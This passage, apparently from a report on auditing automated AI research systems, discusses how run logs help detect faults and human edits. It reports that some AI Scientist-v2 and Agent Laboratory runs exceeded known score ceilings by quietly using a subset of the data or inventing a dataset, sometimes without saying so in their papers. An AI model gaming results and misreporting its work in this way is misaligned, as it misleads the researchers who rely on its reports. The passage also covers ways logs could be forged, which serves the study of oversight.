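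A simultaneous change to several agents' instructions may not be a human edit. Sibyl, which had sorted 416 recurring problems by type, automatically adds selected lessons to the instructions of the agents concerned, so all its planning agents could receive the same new sentence on the same day without anyone typing it. Wang and colleagues also warn that their raw event counts may include repeats after a run resumes, so the log can overstate the number of steps.

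### How much logs help

No experiment seems to have measured how well readers can detect human patches. The closest controlled evidence concerns other faults. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a language model to check whether finished research projects from two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, had a particular fault. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the run logs and generated code.

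The test used 200 projects for each of four faults, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The faults were data leakage (information from the test data getting into training), metric misuse (choosing or reporting measures that flatter the result), post-hoc selection (trying many methods on the test data and reporting the best), and choosing benchmarks that are too easy.

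| Fault | Correct answers, paper alone | Correct answers, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

Given only the paper, the model did little better than guessing. Adding the logs and code improved its detection of every fault, most of all data leakage. Luo and colleagues credit both the logs and the code, but their results table has no condition with only the logs or only the code, so it can't show which mattered more.

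The two systems produced some of these faults, and the researchers planted others that were rare or absent, such as data leakage and metric misuse. None of them were human patches. To plant a leak, the researchers changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the logs to match. The logs therefore described the fault that the model was meant to detect. Detection would probably be harder when a developer restarts a job or changes a limit by hand, because the log may contain no record of it.

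False alarms would also be a problem in practice. On average, the model with full access caught 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If 10 of 100 projects were faulty, it would flag about 35, and only eight of those would be faulty. A flag from such a tool would therefore justify looking at the logs but wouldn't establish that a project is faulty.

The same study includes a check that doesn't require knowing which fault to expect. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random in some datasets, so no valid method should have scored much above 80% or 70% on the test data. Three of 20 AI Scientist-v2 runs scored 100% and one scored 97.48%. The code showed that the system had used a smaller sample of the data or invented a new dataset, which the papers sometimes didn't mention. One Agent Laboratory run exceeded its ceiling by one point and had also used only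 part of the data. The agent made the change in all these runs, but comparing scores with a known ceiling would also expose some human edits to the data or the grader.

### Changes these tests can miss or misread

A model provider can change the model behind a name without telling its users. The change would affect every branch at once and might remove some errors, as a human repair would. The saved code would stay the same, so the separate-branches test would not detect the change. The best protection is a log that records a dated model version with each request. Providers also retire models, and then nobody can repeat the original run. Luo and colleagues had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet with o3-mini in AI Scientist-v2 because the older model was deprecated on 13 August 2025. DGM's agents also used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a full rerun of its SWE-bench experiments may require a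 replacement model too.

Software updates can have the same effect if a project doesn't pin its package versions, though a saved list of installed packages can show whether an update was responsible. In Auto-RecSys, package mismatches were among the main failures after the baseline changed, and the team could identify them because the agents had recorded the versions that worked.

The tests also assume that the log is genuine. Luo and colleagues could alter theirs to match the planted leaks, and they didn't test whether anyone would notice. Careless changes are easier to catch, because the log has to agree with the saved code and the repository, and few people who delete an awkward line from the log will remember to correct the other two.

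Edits made before logging began leave no sign in the logs. If Fujimura had left his 13 development runs out of the published logs, all five tests would have given the same results.
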